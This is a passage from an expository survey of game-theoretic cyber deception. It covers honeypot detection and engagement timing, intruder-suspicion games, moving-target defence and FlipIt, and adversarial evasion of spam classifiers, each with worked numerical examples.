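| $3 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 2.33 |
| $4 | 1.66 | 2.33 | 2.66 |
| $5 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 3.66 |

The full policy did best from $3 upwards, but the differences were small. At $5, its average corresponds to eleven confirmed machines over three runs, compared with nine for the equal split and seven for random choice. The agent could break into at most four of the twelve real machines per run under any policy, so the full policy was already close to the limit. With a more capable agent, the difference between the policies might be larger or smaller.

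The first screening flagged four of the eight honeypots and none of the real machines, so its true-positive rate was 50 per cent and its false-positive rate was zero. Of the sixteen machines left, a quarter were honeypots. An attacker who gains 10 from attacking a real machine and loses 30 from attacking a honeypot would be indifferent between attacking one of these machines and not attacking. He would have avoided the original network, where 40 per cent of the machines were honeypots.

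The second check made no mistakes on the eight honeypots and eight real machines in the researchers' trial, and it cut the average amount spent on a honeypot after a break-in by 92 per cent. However, the researchers had set up the network so that honeypots and real machines differed in exactly what the check measured. The result shows how much an agent could save with a reliable late check, but not whether such a check would be reliable elsewhere. The honeypots also never adapted to the agent, whereas the defender in Pawlick and colleagues' game changes her machines' appearance in response to the test.

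Detecting honeypots was only part of the full policy's advantage. At $5, the agent spent an average of $0.18 on honeypots under the full policy, $0.20 under random choice and $0.23 under the equal split, so avoiding them could save it little more. When Xie and colleagues removed the first screening, the average number of confirmed machines fell only from 3.66 to 3.33, although spending on honeypots rose to $0.61. Removing the second check reduced the average to 2.66. Removing the rule that lowered a machine's rank as spending on it grew caused the largest drop, to 0.33, because the agent then kept spending on the same machines.

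Another difference from the games is that the agent lost only the money it spent on a honeypot. The attacker in the games loses 30, partly because the defender learns his methods. If an attacker loses only time and money on a honeypot, a larger share of honeypots may slow him down without giving him a reason to leave.

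## How long should an intruder be kept in a honeypot?

Once an intruder has broken into a honeypot, the defender can eject him immediately or let him stay and watch what he does. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Adaptive Honeypot Engagement through Reinforcement Learning of Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, explain why she might wait. Ordinary defences can record simple traces of an attack, such as the address it came from, but an attacker can easily change these. His tools and methods are harder to change, and he reveals them only while he works. Huang and Zhu list three risks of letting him work:

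- He may recognize the honeypot, and then either leave or stay and feed the defender misleading information.
- He may use the honeypot as a base for attacking real systems. A gateway called a honeywall checks the traffic leaving the honeypots, but blocking all of it would give them away.
- Watching him may cost more than the information is worth, partly because the defender has to keep generating fake traffic.

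### A stopping problem

Suppose that watching an intruder yields information worth 10 on the first day and half as much on each day after that. Every day also carries a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 20, for instance because he attacks someone else from the honeypot. (The numbers in this section's examples are illustrative unless a source is named.)

| Day | Value of the information | Expected loss | Total gain so far |
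|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 2 | 10.75 |

The defender should watch for three days and eject him before the fourth, when she would learn 1.25 and expect to lose 2.

The defender can decide one day at a time here because each day's information is worth less than the previous day's. If the intruder looked around for two days before revealing his aim, the information from the three days might be worth 1, 1 and 10. A defender who considered only the next day would eject him at once, although watching for all three days would give her a net gain of 12 − 6 = 6.

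### When little is left to learn

In Pawlick, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), *Optimal Timing in Dynamic and Robust Attacker Engagement During Advanced Persistent Threats*, the intruder moves from machine to machine without knowing which are honeypots. The defender always sees where he is. Her problem is a Markov decision process with the following parts:

- **State:** the kind of machine he is in, and the value of what she could still learn about him.
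- **Action:** how long she waits before ejecting him.
- **Reward:** in a honeypot, she gains information at a steady rate until none is left, minus the cost of running the honeypot. In a real machine, she learns nothing and suffers damage for as long as he stays.
- **Objective:** the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting as much as earlier ones.

The defender's best policy is to keep an intruder in a honeypot as long as there is anything left to learn. This carries no risk in the model, because she can eject him the moment he moves to a real machine. If he is in a real machine, she should eject him at once if the remaining information is below a threshold, and let him continue if it is above the threshold, in the hope that he enters a honeypot.

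For example, suppose the intruder spends a day in each machine and half the machines are real. The defender loses 3 for each day he spends in a real machine. Each day he spends in a honeypot gives her information worth 10, and running the honeypot costs her 2. If he starts in a real machine, he visits an average of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 real machines before he reaches a honeypot, so she expects to lose 6 first. If the remaining information is worth U and can be collected within one day, she gains 0.8U from the honeypot after running costs. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if 0.8U > 6, or U > 7.5.

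| Share of real machines | Expected damage before he reaches a honeypot | Remaining information that justifies waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 7.5 |
| 60% | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| 70% | 10 | 18.3 |
| Above 73% | More than 11 | No amount |

The threshold rises steeply because a larger share of real machines also makes the intruder more likely to leave each honeypot for a real machine. Pawlick and colleagues say the threshold falls as real machines become more common, but it rises under their formula, which gives the figures in the table.

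Pawlick and colleagues also let the intruder choose how long to spend in each machine to hurt the defender most. With half the machines real and information worth 20 in total, a very slow intruder leaves her with 8 on average. She gains 0.8 × 20 = 16 if he starts in a honeypot, and nothing if he starts in a real machine, because she ejects him. A very quick intruder divides his time equally between real machines and honeypots, so the two days of honeypot time she needs come with two days of damage, which leaves her with 20 − 4 − 6 = 10. The slow intruder is worse for her here, but if a day in a real machine did 5 in damage instead of 3, the quick one would leave her only 6. They take the smaller of the two values as an approximate worst case, since they have not proved that intermediate speeds are no worse for her.

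The policy was tested in five simulated attacks on a network of 20 machines, four of them honeypots. In three attacks, it ejected the intruder at about the best moment for the defender. But the policy maximizes only the average result, and the defender lost heavily when an intruder spent a long time in real machines.

### Where the intruder is

Huang and Zhu object that the total amount a defender can learn is hard to know and may have no upper limit. Their model leaves out this total and tracks only the intruder's location. The intruder can be in one of eleven honeypots, in the real network, or gone. The honeypots are linked in the same way as the systems they imitate.

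When the intruder is in a honeypot, the defender can eject him, silently record what he does, or interact with him at a low or high level. High interaction takes more resources, but it tends to hold him longer and make him less likely to reach the real network. If he is in the real network, she can eject him or lure him into the honeypots by deliberately exposing weaknesses in them.

This is a semi-Markov decision process, an MDP in which the time spent in each state is random. The defender maximizes her expected total reward, with a reward at time t multiplied by e^(−γt), so later rewards count for less. The value v(s) of having the intruder at location s satisfies

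v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + Z(s, a, s′) × v(s′)].

In this equation, a is the defender's action, P is the probability that the intruder moves to s′ next, R is the discounted reward she collects before he moves, and Z is the average discount on everything after that. Suppose he stays in a honeypot for two days on average, with the same chance of leaving at every moment, so that he leaves at a rate of 0.5 per day. If the discount rate γ is 0.1 per day, information worth 10 a day brings her 10/(0.5 + 0.1) = 16.7, compared with 20 without discounting. Whatever follows counts for 0.5/0.6, or 83 per cent, of its value at the time he moves.

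In Huang and Zhu's example, the intruder mainly wants the database. The best policy uses high interaction only in the honeypot that imitates the database, and low interaction in the three honeypots that connect to the real network. In the long run, the intruder spends 91 per cent of his time in the honeypots, including 41 per cent in the one that imitates the database. These shares assume that he never leaves for good. If he had even a small chance of doing so after each move, he would eventually leave.

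Huang and Zhu discount the future because new information becomes scarcer and old information less useful. But discounting shrinks future losses at the same rate as future gains. If the expected loss in the first example halved every day along with the information, the daily profit would stay positive (8, 4, 2, 1 and so on), and the defender would never eject the intruder. The best action in their model therefore depends on where the intruder is, not on how long the defender has watched him.

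A defender rarely knows the probabilities in such a model, so Huang and Zhu also test Q-learning. This method estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every move. Averaged over 100 simulated runs, one such estimate reached the correct value after about 400 moves. A single intruder might leave long before that. Huang and Zhu suggest that the defender may have to learn from a group of attackers who behave alike. To learn, she also has to try actions that may turn out badly, on intruders who can do real damage. In this model, an intruder who recognizes the honeypot leaves. Huang and Zhu defer to future work the case of an intruder who stays and misleads the learning program.

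In *Network- and Device-Level Cyber Deception for Contested Environments Using RL and LLMs*, Sahu, Paul and Macwan (2026) give the defender no option to eject the intruder. Their learning program redirects his traffic to fake power-grid devices, whose replies a language model generates, and its reward increases the longer he stays engaged. They use an ordinary Markov decision process because semi-Markov models require the defender to model how long each stage lasts. An episode ends when the intruder disrupts a real device, leaves, or has engaged with the decoys for long enough.

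### When the intruder grows suspicious

The timing model's policy does not depend on the intruder's suspicions, but they are central to a model by Horák, Zhu and Bošanský (2017), which Pawlick and colleagues describe in their survey. In this model, the intruder moves through the layers of a network and chooses when to steal data, without being sure whether a detector has spotted him. The defender knows whether it has, and decides whether to eject him or keep watching.

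This is a one-sided partially observable stochastic game. The state changes partly by chance and partly through the players' actions ("stochastic"), and only one player sees all of it ("one-sided"). Slides from TECOSA (2022), a research centre at KTH in Stockholm, describe the game as zero-sum, with discounted payoffs and no fixed end. The intruder sees only a signal of the state and has to form a belief about the rest.

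An intruder's belief about whether he has been spotted depends on how the defender treats the intruders she spots. Suppose the detector has a 20 per cent chance each day of spotting an intruder it has missed so far. If the defender ejected everyone she spotted, an intruder still inside would know she hadn't spotted him. The table compares two other policies, assuming he knows which one she follows.

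| Days inside | His belief that she is watching, if she ejects nobody | The same, if she ejects half of those spotted each day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% |
| 3 | 49% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 22% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |

Now suppose he can either take the files he has found, which are worth 4 whether or not she is watching, or go deeper, which is worth 10 if she isn't watching and nothing if she is. If b is the probability he assigns to her watching, he goes deeper when 10(1 − b) is more than 4, which means when b is below 60 per cent. If she ejects nobody, he takes the files on the fifth day. If she ejects half of those she has spotted each day, his belief never passes 25 per cent and he keeps going deeper, which does no harm while she is watching. Ejecting 30 per cent a day would be just enough to keep him going deeper, because his belief would level off at 58 per cent. As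 in the signalling games, she can't lower the average belief of all intruders, because those she ejects learn that she had spotted them.

To solve such a game, a computer treats the intruder's belief as the state. The defender can work out this belief because she knows everything he has seen. For any fixed plan of his, the payoff he can guarantee is a straight line when plotted against his belief, and the value of the game at each belief is given by the highest line there. In the example, the lines are 4 and 10(1 − b), which cross at 60 per cent. In a longer game, the payoff from going deeper depends on the value of the game at tomorrow's belief. The computer starts with a guess at the value for every belief, works out the best play for today, and uses the resulting values as its next guess. Discounting makes the error shrink with each repetition.

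In Horák and colagues' equilibrium, the defender keeps the intruder in the network as long as the intruder is confident that he hasn't been detected, and ejects him otherwise. They also examined how well the solution works if the intruder doesn't know how good the detector is. According to the survey, the model's network is simplified. *When to Deceive* (2025) builds on a similar game, in which the defender has full information and the attacker only some. It adds a second layer in which the defender decides when to deploy a deception during the attacker's stay in the system.

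### Before the defender knows who he is

In all these models, the defender can tell an intruder from an employee, at least once her detector has spotted him. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes a multistage game in which she cannot tell them apart. Each user has a hidden type between 0 and 1, which measures how much damage he could do. At every stage, the user and the defender both act, and she updates her belief about his type using Bayes' rule. In the case study, an intruder passes through three stages in a computer network and then reaches a simulated chemical plant, where he can falsify sensor readings.

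An intruder has to weigh an immediate gain against staying hidden until he reaches a better position. For example, suppose 5 per cent of users are intruders, and employees ask for extra access in one stage out of ten. If intruders ask in half of the stages, one request raises the defender's belief that a user is an intruder from 5 to 21 per cent, and a second in the next stage raises it to 57 per cent. If intruders ask no more often than employees, their requests don't raise it, but they advance more slowly. Zhang and colleagues find that the more the defender trusts a user, the less she defends, and the more readily an intruder attacks. Waiting can therefore save her from ejecting an innocent employee, but she may learn little about a patient intruder.

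In this game, only the user has a hidden type. *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (2019) also gives the defender a hidden type, so both sides can deceive.

### Conflicting advice and uncertain inputs

Suppose an intruder in a honeypot has begun to suspect something but has not yet revealed his aim. Under the timing model, the defender should keep him because she can still learn something, but under Horák and colleagues' equilibrium she should eject him. The recommendations are reversed for an unsuspecting intruder who has nothing left to reveal. Under Huang and Zhu's policy, she would treat both intruders the same way if they were in the same honeypot. A defender who worries mainly about misleading information has the most reason to act on an intruder's suspicion, but she cannot observe it directly.

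To use the timing model, a defender needs to know the total value of the information and the damage an intruder does per day in real machines. Pawlick and colleagues suggest estimating the damage from the harm each vulnerability could cause and the likelihood that the intruder exploits it. Small errors in the model's inputs can reverse its advice. In the earlier example, a defender with 20 left to learn should let the intruder stay in a real machine if 70 per cent of the machines he might visit are real, but eject him at once if 74 per cent are.

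In the first stopping problem, the speed at which information runs out matters more than the risk.

| Daily fall in the value of information | Daily chance of a loss of 20 | Days to watch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 2 |
| 50% | 10% | 3 |
| 50% | 5% | 4 |
| 25% | 10% | 6 |
| 10% | 10% | 16 |

If the defender planned for the last row but the information actually halved each day, watching for 16 days would lose her 12 instead of earning her 11.5. She could correct this mistake after a day or two if she could judge the value of what she was learning. The daily risk is harder to learn from a single intruder. Three days would pass without a loss 73 per cent of the time if the risk were 10 per cent, and 86 per cent of the time if it were 5 per cent, so three such days would hardly help her tell which risk she faced.

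## How often should a system change its configuration, and to what?

A defender may change a network's addresses after an intruder has mapped them. If he doesn't realise this, he now holds a false belief, as she intended, so she has deceived him even in the strict sense, although what he learned was true at the time and nobody told him anything false. If he knows that the addresses change but not how, he has only lost a true belief, which counts as deception only on the wider definition. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense*, compare this technique, called moving-target defence, to the shell game, in which players lose track of a pea because the operator keeps moving the shells. Unlike Pawlick and colleagues, they don't count it as deception in the strict sense, because the defender gives out no false information.

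The defender has to decide what to change to and when. Each choice affects the other, but they are easier to understand separately.

### What to change to

Suppose a system can run in configuration A or B, and the attacker has to prepare for one of them before each period. The defender loses 8 from a successful attack if the system is running A and 4 if it is running B, and she loses nothing if he guesses wrong. (Numbers in this section's examples are illustrative unless a source is named.) If she always runs B, he attacks B and she loses 4 per period. If she runs A with probability p, she loses 8p on average when he attacks A and 4(1 − p) when he attacks B. The two losses are equal at p = 1/3, where she loses an average of 8/3, or about 2.67, whichever he attacks.

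Changing the configuration also causes a loss, such as an interruption to the service. If the defender makes a fresh draw each period, the configuration changes in 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of periods. The draws reduce her loss from attacks by 4 − 8/3 = 4/3 per period, so they are worthwhile only if each change loses her less than (4/3)/(4/9) = 3. Above that, she should stay with B and lose 4 per period. Randomising less doesn't help, because if each change loses her exactly 3, running A with probability 1/6 gives a total loss of 4.17 per period, compared with 4 if she either stays with B or runs A with probability 1/3.

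She could make fewer changes by keeping each configuration for longer. Suppose that in each period she leaves A with probability 1/5 and B with probability 1/10. The system still runs A a third of the time, but it changes in only 13 per cent of periods. She still loses 8/3 against an attacker who knows only these long-run shares. But an attacker who finds out which configuration ran in the last period will attack that one, and she then loses (1/3) × 0.8 × 8 + (2/3) × 0.9 × 4 = 4.53, which is worse than never changing. Independent draws avoid this because he learns nothing about the next configuration from the last one.

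The configurations should also have different weaknesses. If A and B share a flaw that lets the attacker cause a loss of 3, no mixture of the two can bring the defender's loss below 3. She should then run A only a quarter of the time, and the largest loss she should accept to make a change falls from 3 to 2.67. Cho and colleagues likewise warn that shuffling achieves little when only one or two kinds of software can perform the task.

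### When to change

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) studies timing alone by reducing the system to a single resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can move at any time, and whoever moved last controls the resource. The defender moves by resetting the password or reinstalling the server, and the attacker by stealing the password or breaking in again. Every move has a cost. Neither player sees the other's moves, and a player learns who was in control only by moving. Each player tries to maximize the fraction of time it controls the resource minus its average cost of moving.

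In the simplest version, both players move at fixed intervals from a random starting time. Let a move cost the defender k₀ and the attacker k₁, measured in hours of control, with k₀ less than k₁. Let α₀ and α₁ be the number of moves each makes per hour. If she moves at least as often as he does, he moves between two of her moves with probability α₁/α₀. His move falls at a random point in that interval, so when he does move he controls half of it on average. Their payoffs per hour are therefore

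defender: 1 − α₁/(2α₀) − k₀α₀
attacker: α₁/(2α₀) − k₁α₁ = α₁ × [1/(2α₀) − k₁].

If α₀ is above 1/(2k₁), the bracket is negative and the attacker should give up. If α₀ is below it, he gains by attacking more often, at least until he moves as often as she does. He will settle for a lower rate than hers only if

α₀ = 1/(2k₁).

This must also be the defender's best rate. Setting the derivative of her payoff to zero gives α₁/(2α₀²) = k₀, so

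α₁ = 2k₀α₀² = k₀/(2k₁²).

Suppose the defender gives up the equivalent of 1 hour of control each time she moves, and the attacker gives up the equivalent of 2 hours. She then moves every 4 hours and he moves every 8. He controls the system (1/8)/(2 × 1/4) = 25 per cent of the time, and she controls it the other 75 per cent. After subtracting the 25 per cent that each gives up by moving, she is left with 50 per cent and he is left with nothing.

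The defender's rate in this equilibrium depends on the attacker's cost, not on her own. If her cost fell from an hour to 15 minutes, she would still move every 4 hours, but he would attack only every 32 hours and she would hold the system 94 per cent of the time. Van Dijk and colleagues recommend reducing the defender's cost as much as possible, for example by running servers as virtual machines, which she can quickly rebuild from a clean copy.

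The defender can also gain by committing to a rate. If she announces that she will move slightly more often than every 4 hours, the attacker does best to give up. She then controls the system all the time and keeps almost 75 per cent after costs. Without the commitment, she would slow down once he gave up, and he would return.

This works only if the attacker can't predict exactly when the defender moves. Someone who has stolen a password can detect a reset by trying to log in. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore consider an attacker who learns, each time he moves, when the defender last moved. If she moves every 4 hours, he soon knows her schedule and moves immediately after her every time.

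One remedy is exponential timing, in which the chance that the defender will move in the next minute is always the same, so the time of her last move doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. Another is to wait a fixed time after each move, plus an exponentially distributed random delay. The table applies the results to costs of 1 and 2 hours.

| Defender's timing | What the attacker knows | His response | Her share of control | Her payoff after costs |
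|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 4 hours | Only the costs | Moves every 8 hours | 75% | 50% |
| Slightly more often than every 4 hours | Her rate | Gives up | 100% | Almost 75% |
| Every 4 hours | When she last moved | Moves right after her | Almost 0% | −25% |
| Slightly more often than every 2 hours | When she last moved | Gives up | 100% | Almost 50% |
| At random, every 2 hours on average | When she last moved | Gives up | 100% | 50% |
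| A wait of 2.4 hours plus a random delay averaging 1.2 hours | When she last moved | Gives up | 100% | 72% |

The last row comes from a computer search, so a better schedule may exist. The fixed wait lets the defender move less often, while the random delay still prevents the attacker from timing his move well enough to repay its cost. Across the cost ratios that van Dijk and colleagues tried, adding the wait raised the defender's payoff by 15 to 140 per cent compared with exponential timing.

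Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) apply the game to resetting passwords, replacing encryption keys, rebuilding virtual machines and auditing cloud services. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extends it from one resource to several. But a defender in the basic game only takes back the same system, so the attacker can break in again as easily as before. She can use the game to decide when to reinstall a server, but not whether to put different software on it.

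### Changes with different costs

Zhu and Başar (2013) model moving-target defence as a zero-sum game with many rounds. According to *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense* (Li and Zheng, 2019), both players in this model choose at random in each round and immediately get feedback on their payoffs. This feedback helps a defender who doesn't know in advance how much she would lose from each attack. In the two-configuration example, she might start by running A half the time. The attacker would attack A, and she would lose 4 on average. As she learned how much she lost from attacks on A and B, she could run A less often, until she was running it in one period out of three.

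Li and Zheng object that many real conflicts are not zero-sum and that the model gives every change the same cost. The defender may also lack the feedback that the model relies on. Li, Shen and Zheng (2020) point out in *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* that a defender often can't tell in real time whether a stealthy attacker has broken in.

Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2017) modelled a web application as a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The defender commits to a probability for each configuration without knowing which type of attacker she faces. The application can use the programming language PHP or Python and the database MySQL or PostgreSQL, which gives four configurations. The defender assigns a probability of 15 per cent to a "script kiddie", who attacks the languages, 35 per cent to a database hacker, and 50 per cent to a "mainstream hacker", who can attack everything. The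 three types have 351 attacks between them. The attackers' gains and the defender's losses come from severity scores that the US National Vulnerability Database gave to flaws between 2013 and 2016. Li and colleagues used the same data in their tests.

The costs of changing configuration are simulated. The next table gives Li and colleagues' version, which adds 2 to every cost for updating the system.

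| From | To PHP, MySQL | To Python, MySQL | To PHP, PostgreSQL | To Python, PostgreSQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP, MySQL | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Python, MySQL | 4 | 2 | 11 | 7 |
| PHP, PostgreSQL | 8 | 11 | 2 | 12 |
| Python, PostgreSQL | 12 | 7 | 12 | 2 |

The baseline defender chooses each of the four configurations with equal probability. In Li and colleagues' tests, when switching costs were low, the best rule under the 2017 model was to choose with equal probability between the two PostgreSQL configurations, where attacks did less damage. As switching costs rose, the total cost of the 2017 model's rule grew more slowly than the baseline's. At the highest switching costs, the rule was to choose with equal probability between the two MySQL configurations instead. According to the table, the average switching cost per period is 3 for the MySQL pair and 7 for the PostgreSQL pair.

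In the 2017 model, the defender picks the next configuration with the same probabilities whatever the system is running now, although the cost of a change depends on the current configuration. For example, changing directly from PHP with MySQL to Python with PostgreSQL has a cost of 12, but going through Python with MySQL has a total cost of 4 + 7 = 11. To plan such a route, the defender needs a rule that depends on the current configuration.

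### Choosing both at once

The best interval between changes depends on which configurations the defender uses. Suppose that in the two-configuration example a break-in costs her 8 a day at A or 4 a day at B for as long as it lasts. An attacker who has guessed right needs two days on average to break in, with the same chance of success at every moment. Each time she updates the system, he has to start again. Updating the current configuration costs her 2, and changing to the other costs 5. If she acts every τ days, an attacker who has guessed right controls the system for an average of

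τ − 2(1 − e^(−τ/2))

days in each period. The table shows her average loss per day, including the cost of her own actions.

| Days between actions | Always B | A one time in three, B otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 2.47 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 2.77 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 2.93 | 2.35 |

The defender loses 2.35 a day if she randomises and waits four days between changes. If she instead first found the best interval for B, about two days, and only then considered randomising, she would stay with B and lose 2.47 a day. Randomising makes each day of waiting less harmful, so she can make changes less often and spread the larger loss from each change over more days.

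In Li and Zheng's model, the defender chooses when to change the configuration and what to change it to together. For each configuration, she commits to a probability of moving to every other one and to the length of the next period. The attacker knows this rule, learns the previous configuration at the end of each period, and attacks the configuration that gives him the most expected time in control. The defender minimizes her long-run average loss, which makes her problem a semi-Markov decision process, like Huang and Zhu's honeypot problem.

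They tested the model on simulated systems with 5 to 30 configurations and random attack times and switching costs. One baseline chose each configuration with equal probability, and the other set the probabilities so that the attacker expected the same time in control whichever configuration he attacked. Both baselines used the best single interval for all configurations. The joint rule did better than both, and its advantage grew with the number of configurations. When all switching costs were similar, the second baseline did nearly as well as the joint rule.

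Li and colleagues' 2020 model adds several types of attacker and lets the defender rule out some changes. They call it a Markov Stackelberg game because the defender commits to a rule that depends on the system's current state. They used the web-application data to compare it with the 2017 model and with equal probabilities. Switching costs and severity scores had no common unit, so they multiplied the costs by a weight, which they varied from 0 to 2.5.

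With a fixed interval, the new rule gave substantially lower total costs than the other two. But for weights between 0.4 and 1.6, it moved the system to PHP with PostgreSQL and left it there. Attacks succeed immediately in this test, so the defender accepted a break-in every period because changing would have cost her more. The 2017 model also allows her to choose one configuration with certainty, which would give the same long-run cost. So in this range, the gap between the two models probably comes from the approximate method used to solve the older one. Li and colleagues blame that method for inaccurate results in a related test.

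When the defender could also choose the interval, all three methods did better, and the two older ones improved most. But once the weight on switching costs passed 0.3, all three used the longest interval allowed, 2.6 time units, so the best interval may have been longer. The attack times are also rough, because Li and colleagues used a score from 0 to 10 for how easy each flaw is to exploit as the speed of the attack. A flaw with a score of 10 takes 0.1 time units to exploit on average. An attacker who guessed right would then control the system for 96 per cent of a 2.6-unit period, and for 37 per cent of even the shortest period allowed, 0.1 units. If real attacks took longer, frequent changes would protect the system better than these results suggest.

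### Attackers who keep up

A defender who doesn't know the costs and attack times can try to learn a rule from experience, but the attacker can adapt too. Suppose that, in the first two-configuration example, she switches after every successful attack. An attacker who expects this attacks the other configuration next and succeeds every time. She loses an average of (8 + 4)/2 = 6 per period from attacks, plus the cost of each change. Choosing the configuration by coin toss each period would have limited her average loss from attacks to 4.

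Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games*, found a similar cycle in a simulation of the same web application, with a fixed interval between changes. They compared four defenders: one that chose every configuration with equal probability, one that followed the 2017 model's rule, and two that learned by trial and error. The first learner did not account for an attacker who adapts. In one configuration, each time it switched to a more promising defence, the attacker changed his attack to exploit it, and the learner did worse than the defender that used equal probabilities.

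The second learner, their own method, works out the attacker's best response before each update of its rule. It did better than choosing configurations with equal probability from all four starting configurations, and better than both other methods from two of them. It trains against a simulated attacker because learning from real attacks would take far too many of them. Its rule is therefore only as good as the simulation's assumptions about which attacks are possible and how much harm they do.

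An attacker who works quickly can defeat even an unpredictable rule. Suppose he needs six hours to map a network after each change, and the defender changes it once a day. His map is then incomplete for a quarter of the time. If a better tool cuts the mapping to 15 minutes, his map is incomplete for only 1 per cent of the time. To raise that to a quarter again, the defender would have to change the network every hour, 24 times as often as before.

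Cho and colleagues warn that frequent changes can also interrupt service for users and waste resources when nobody is attacking. The defender can instead wait for an alarm before changing anything, but then an intruder who sets off no alarm can stay indefinitely. Cho and colleagues describe hybrid schemes that change the system after an alarm or after a maximum time without one.

The cost of a change depends on which part of the system the defender changes. Cho and colleagues report a survey by Farris and Cybenko, who asked 120 security experts to rate 39 techniques by cost and effectiveness. The experts rated randomising a program's memory layout or instruction set best and randomising the network worst. Cho and colleagues object that the survey measured effectiveness only by how much work each technique made for the attacker.

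False information can reduce the number of changes a system needs. Cho and colleagues suggest using decoys to delay the attacker and changing the configuration once he recognizes them. In *Deceptive Routing in Relay Networks* (Clark, Zhu and colleagues, 2012), an attacker jams traffic in a wireless network, and the defender sends a fake stream of messages along a separate path so that the attacker wastes effort on it. If the attacker can jam only one of two streams and can't tell them apart, he misses the real one half the time, and the defender doesn't have to move it.

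## How do deception games apply to machine learning?

A classifier is a program that learns from correctly labeled examples to sort inputs into groups, such as spam and legitimate email. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input after training so that the classifier puts it in the wrong group. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training examples so that the classifier learns a wrong rule, and it may then also misclassify inputs the attacker never touched.

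The defender can use deception too, by hiding which classifier she will use or by planting false weaknesses in it.

| Method | Deceiver | What the other side gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Attacker | The type of one input |
| Poisoning | Attacker | What each type normally looks like |
| Random choice of classifier | Defender | Which classifier will judge the input |
| Planted weakness | Defender | How to fool the classifier |

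### Raising the pass mark

Evasion resembles the signalling games with costly disguises, except that the attacker now sends the signal. (The numbers in this section's examples are illustrative unless attributed to a source.) Suppose an email filter scores each message for how legitimate it looks. Spam scores up to 5 and honest mail scores more, so a pass mark of 5 would separate them if nobody altered their messages. But a spammer gains 6 if his message gets through and loses 2 for each point he adds to its score, so he will add up to 3 points, enough to raise a message from 5 to 8. To keep out all spam, the defender has to raise the pass mark to just above 8, and the filter then rejects every honest message that scores between 5 and 8.

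The defender may do better to let some spam through. Suppose 100 spam messages and 100 honest ones arrive each day. Of the spam, 40 messages naturally score between 2 and 3, 20 between 3 and 4, 10 between 4 and 5, and the rest below 2. Of the honest messages, 5 score between 5 and 6, 10 between 6 and 7, 20 between 7 and 8, and the rest higher. The defender loses 1 for each spam message that gets through and 3 for each honest one the filter rejects.

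| Pass mark | Spam that gets through | Honest messages rejected | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 6 | 30 | 5 | 45 |
| 7 | 10 | 15 | 55 |
| Just above 8 | 0 | 35 | 105 |

The best pass mark is 6. If each point cost the spammer 4 instead of 2, he would add at most 1.5 points. Assuming the messages are spread evenly within each point, the best pass mark would then be 5.5, and the defender would lose only 17.5. She therefore gains a lot by basing the score on features that are expensive to fake.

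The table assumes that honest senders never change their messages. If they had the same gain and costs as the spammer, those scoring between 5 and 8 would all find it worthwhile to reach a mark just above 8. The filter would then separate the two types perfectly, as in a separating equilibrium, but the honest senders would spend about 75 a day in total to raise their scores.

### Expecting the spammer's changes

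In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled this contest with many features instead of one score. The defender's payoff rises with each correct classification and falls with each mistake and each feature she measures. The attacker can change only malicious inputs. His payoff rises when one passes as innocent and falls with each feature he changes.

Their filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent clues and adds up their weight:

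log [P(spam | x)/P(honest | x)] = log [P(spam)/P(honest)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam)/P(xᵢ | honest)].

Here x is the message and xᵢ is its value for feature i, such as whether it contains a certain word. The filter labels the message spam if the total is above a threshold, which depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The attacker looks for the least burdensome set of changes that brings the total down to the threshold. Suppose he has to lower the total by 5 and has three changes to choose from.

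| Change | Lowers the total by | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 |

B gives the largest reduction for its cost and A the next largest, but changing both costs 5. Changing B and C is enough and costs 4. The attacker makes these two changes if getting the message through is worth more than 4 to him, and otherwise leaves the message unchanged. Finding the lowest-cost set of changes is NP-hard when there are many features, so Dalvi and colleagues round the weights to multiples of a fixed step. A computer can then build a nearly exact solution one feature at a time.

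The defender first trains a filter as if nobody altered any messages. The attacker then finds the best changes to make against that filter, assuming that the defender doesn't expect an attack. The defender anticipates those changes and replaces the filter with the one that does best against them.

Dalvi and colleagues stop there because finding the full equilibrium is usually impractical. With only five yes-or-no features, there are 32 possible messages and more than four billion (2³²) ways to classify them. They prove that an equilibrium always exists if the attacker can make each change either at a fixed cost or not at all, but finding it requires the exact probability of every message. They also object that equilibrium strategies assume an optimal opponent, which is highly unrealistic here in their view.

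In their experiments on spam, a filter that allowed for the attacker could greatly outperform one trained in the standard way. But the model assumes that each side fully knows the other's costs and payoffs, and the filter that allows for the attacker is the best one only against the changes it was designed to counter. In the earlier example, spammers who face a pass mark of 5 raise their messages' scores to exactly 5. A defender who expects this can reject messages that score exactly 5 and catch all 70 without losing any honest mail. Once the spammers notice, they will aim for 5.01, and nearly all of them will get through again.

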